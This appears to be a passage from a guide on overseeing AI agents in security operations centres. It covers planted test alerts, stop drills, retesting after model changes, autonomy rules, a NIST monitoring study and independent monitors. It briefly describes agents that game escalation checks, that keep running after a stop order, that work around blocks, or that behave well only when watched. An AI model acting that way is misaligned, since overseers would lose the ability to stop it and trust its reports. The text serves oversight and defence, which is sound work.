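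Planting imitation attacks among the alerts exposes an agent that closes everything, because it fails on the first one. Setting a lower limit on escalations takes even less work. If the agent normally escalates 100 alerts a day to analysts, software can warn the SOC on any day when it escalates fewer than 50. That would also catch an agent that closes everything, but not one that escalates 100 harmless alerts and closes the real attack.

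The SOC can also recheck more of the closures most likely to be wrong. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, about 18% of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records belonged to the attack, compared with roughly 9% of the other closures. Both rates would be much lower in a normal SOC, but closures after empty searches would probably still be wrong more often. Some rechecks should remain random, since nobody can predict every way an agent can go wrong.

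### Stop drills

A stop drill tests whether the switch works and whether the person on duty will use it. A tester could start an agent that writes a numbered line to a file every two seconds, then tell the on-call analyst, without warning, to stop it. If the tester gives the order at line 40 and the file ends at line 340, the agent kept running for ten minutes after the order. The file is better evidence than the control panel, which may show the agent as stopped while a program it started is still writing.

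*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, might not be effective for agents, which is a reason to test them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and to be able to return to a version known to behave well. A drill should therefore continue until the agent has been restored to that version and is working again.

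An easy drill takes place on a weekday morning, with one agent and an analyst who expects it. Harder drills take place at night, involve agents that start other agents, or assume that the identity system is down. After a drill on a whole fleet, someone should compare the company's register of agents with what is still running, because leftover copies are easy to miss, as OpenAI found.

Drills are much better at revealing faults than at proving there are none. Twelve successful monthly drills would still be compatible with a switch that fails about one time in five.

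### Retesting after a change

These results describe the agent only as it was when tested. A new model may change the agent's decisions on the same evidence, a reworded instruction may change what it escalates, and a new tool lets it do things that no earlier test covered. Test results for a monitor that runs on a language model have the same limit.

Uber's practice is a good example. Besides fixing the versions of their detector's models, Li and colleagues fix its instructions, put any update through a formal change process, and first rerun the detector on both their own benchmark and AgentDojo. They also keep adding to what the detector knows. One agent invents variations on known attacks, another runs them in a sealed environment, and a third writes up the useful ones for the detector to consult. The software ranks the variations by

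F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

where ε is how far the attack gets, σ how harmless it appears and τ how much damage it could do. Doubling ε or σ doubles the score, while doubling τ multiplies it by 2.3, so the search leans towards the attacks that would hurt most.

Comparing two versions of a detector attack by attack is more informative than comparing their overall catch rates. Uber's detector caught 28 of the 42 attacks in its own benchmark. If an updated version caught 22, the catch rate would fall from 67% to 52%, but from the totals alone, that drop could be luck. If the new version missed six attacks that the old one caught, and caught none that the old one missed, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. Because a model's answers vary, the team should also run each test several times.

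Elastic worries that a company that trusts an agent because of one model's habits will have to rebuild that trust with every new model. It proposes writing down the method of investigation outside the model, so that evidence about the method still applies when the model changes. The multi-agent design by Tsegai and colleagues offers some support for this. It scored about 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of catch rate and precision when it ran on a small open model, much the same as on GPT-4.1. But they had to test the second model to know this. Elastic, which sells a platform for this kind of work, also recommends a targeted check of each new model.

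### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

With these tests, a SOC can use a rule instead of a general feeling of trust to decide how much freedom an agent gets. The rule should apply to one action on one kind of target at a time, so that a good record on laptops doesn't give the agent more freedom on servers.

| Needed before a step up | Forces a step down |
|---|---|
| Enough correct decisions on this action, judged by people who had not seen the agent's verdict | A seriously harmful action, or an attempt to work around a block |
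| Planted tests caught at the agreed rate | A missed test of a kind the monitor used to catch |
| A successful stop drill | A failed drill, or records that stop arriving |
| A cap on how often the agent can act before somebody looks | The agent reaching the cap |
| Approval by the owner and by someone outside the team that wants the speed | A new model, new instructions or new tools, until the retests succeed |

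Suppose a SOC is considering letting its agent disable ordinary accounts and report it afterwards, instead of asking first. If the SOC will accept one wrongful lockout in 100, it needs 300 correct recommendations in a row. If one is wrong, it needs about 475 in total. An agent that makes three recommendations a day would take 100 days to reach 300, and the supplier may well replace the model before then.

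Replaying recorded cases is much faster than testing on live ones, since a new model can work through 300 old alerts overnight. But old cases contain no new kinds of attack, and a recording cannot react to what the agent does. A sensible compromise is to let a successful replay restore the previous version's permissions, and to require a record on live cases for anything beyond them.

Reducing an agent's freedom should not require a committee's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. However, the SOC must be able to handle the extra reviews. If the agent had been handling 100 actions a day alone, returning it to "ask first" would create 100 requests a day, or nearly 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. A team without those hours would approve requests without reading them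 fully. It would do better to pause the agent's less urgent work and review the rest properly.

### What NIST found

None of these rules comes from an accepted standard. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give a good idea of how far away one is. Their study, which NIST published in March, draws on three workshops held in 2025, the largest with 157 attendees, and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, which the last column here applies to a SOC's alert agent:

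| Category | Question | For the alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still escalate real attacks? |
| Operational | Is its service consistent? | Do its records keep arriving? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Can analysts follow and challenge its reports? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can text in an alert mislead it? |
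| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does it handle personal data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do analysts everywhere lose the skills to work without it? |

Attendees complained that they lacked trusted guidelines for methods and tools, and that they had too few cases with known correct answers to check a system against. They struggled to notice slow declines in performance, to combine logs from many machines, and to learn from other organisations' incidents. Some employers cannot tell which AI services their staff use through personal accounts and devices. The researchers add that it is difficult to detect a system that behaves well only while somebody is watching.

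Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the paper excerpts, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may be neglecting the human side, which fits how little evidence there is on how analysts in working SOCs supervise agents. They also list questions that have no agreed answers, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation.

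The study collects problems and does not test any solutions. Its review stopped at papers from June 2025, before most companies had many agents to monitor. Planted tests address one of the gaps, because the tester knows the correct answer, but they do not prevent another problem that attendees raised, Goodhart's law. Under this law, a measure loses its value once people are under pressure to improve it. If a manager rewards analysts for quick decisions, they will decide faster whether or not they read the evidence.

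### Who checks the monitor

The people who run a monitor should not be the only ones who test it. Tsegai and colleagues found a similar pattern in software. Agents that reviewed their own verdicts made them worse, whereas a separate judge in the improved system corrected 31 wrong proposals without reversing a correct one. In a large company, an internal audit team or the staff who simulate attacks could plant the tests and choose the alerts to recheck. In a small company, a colleague from another shift could do it, as long as the results go to someone other than the head of the SOC.

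A second monitor can watch the first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Independence is hard to achieve, however. All five ordinary designs in the alert study missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have missed only about nine. The designs shared a model and a set of search tools, so a second monitor should use a different model and different search tools, and preferably read different records.

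The agencies also advise having outsiders regularly review systems with powerful permissions. An attendee at one of the NIST workshops said that such evaluations are often done only once, and another asked how anyone can trust a company's internal checks when so many fail. A board learns little about an agent from a January review if the agent's model changed in March. The contract should therefore require the evaluators to repeat their review after any change that triggers an internal retest.

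A company should also let its evaluators choose their own sample of closed alerts, read the original records and report directly to the board. A company that cannot afford evaluators could arrange with another for their SOCs to recheck some of each other's closed alerts, if their lawyers can agree on how to share records full of private data.
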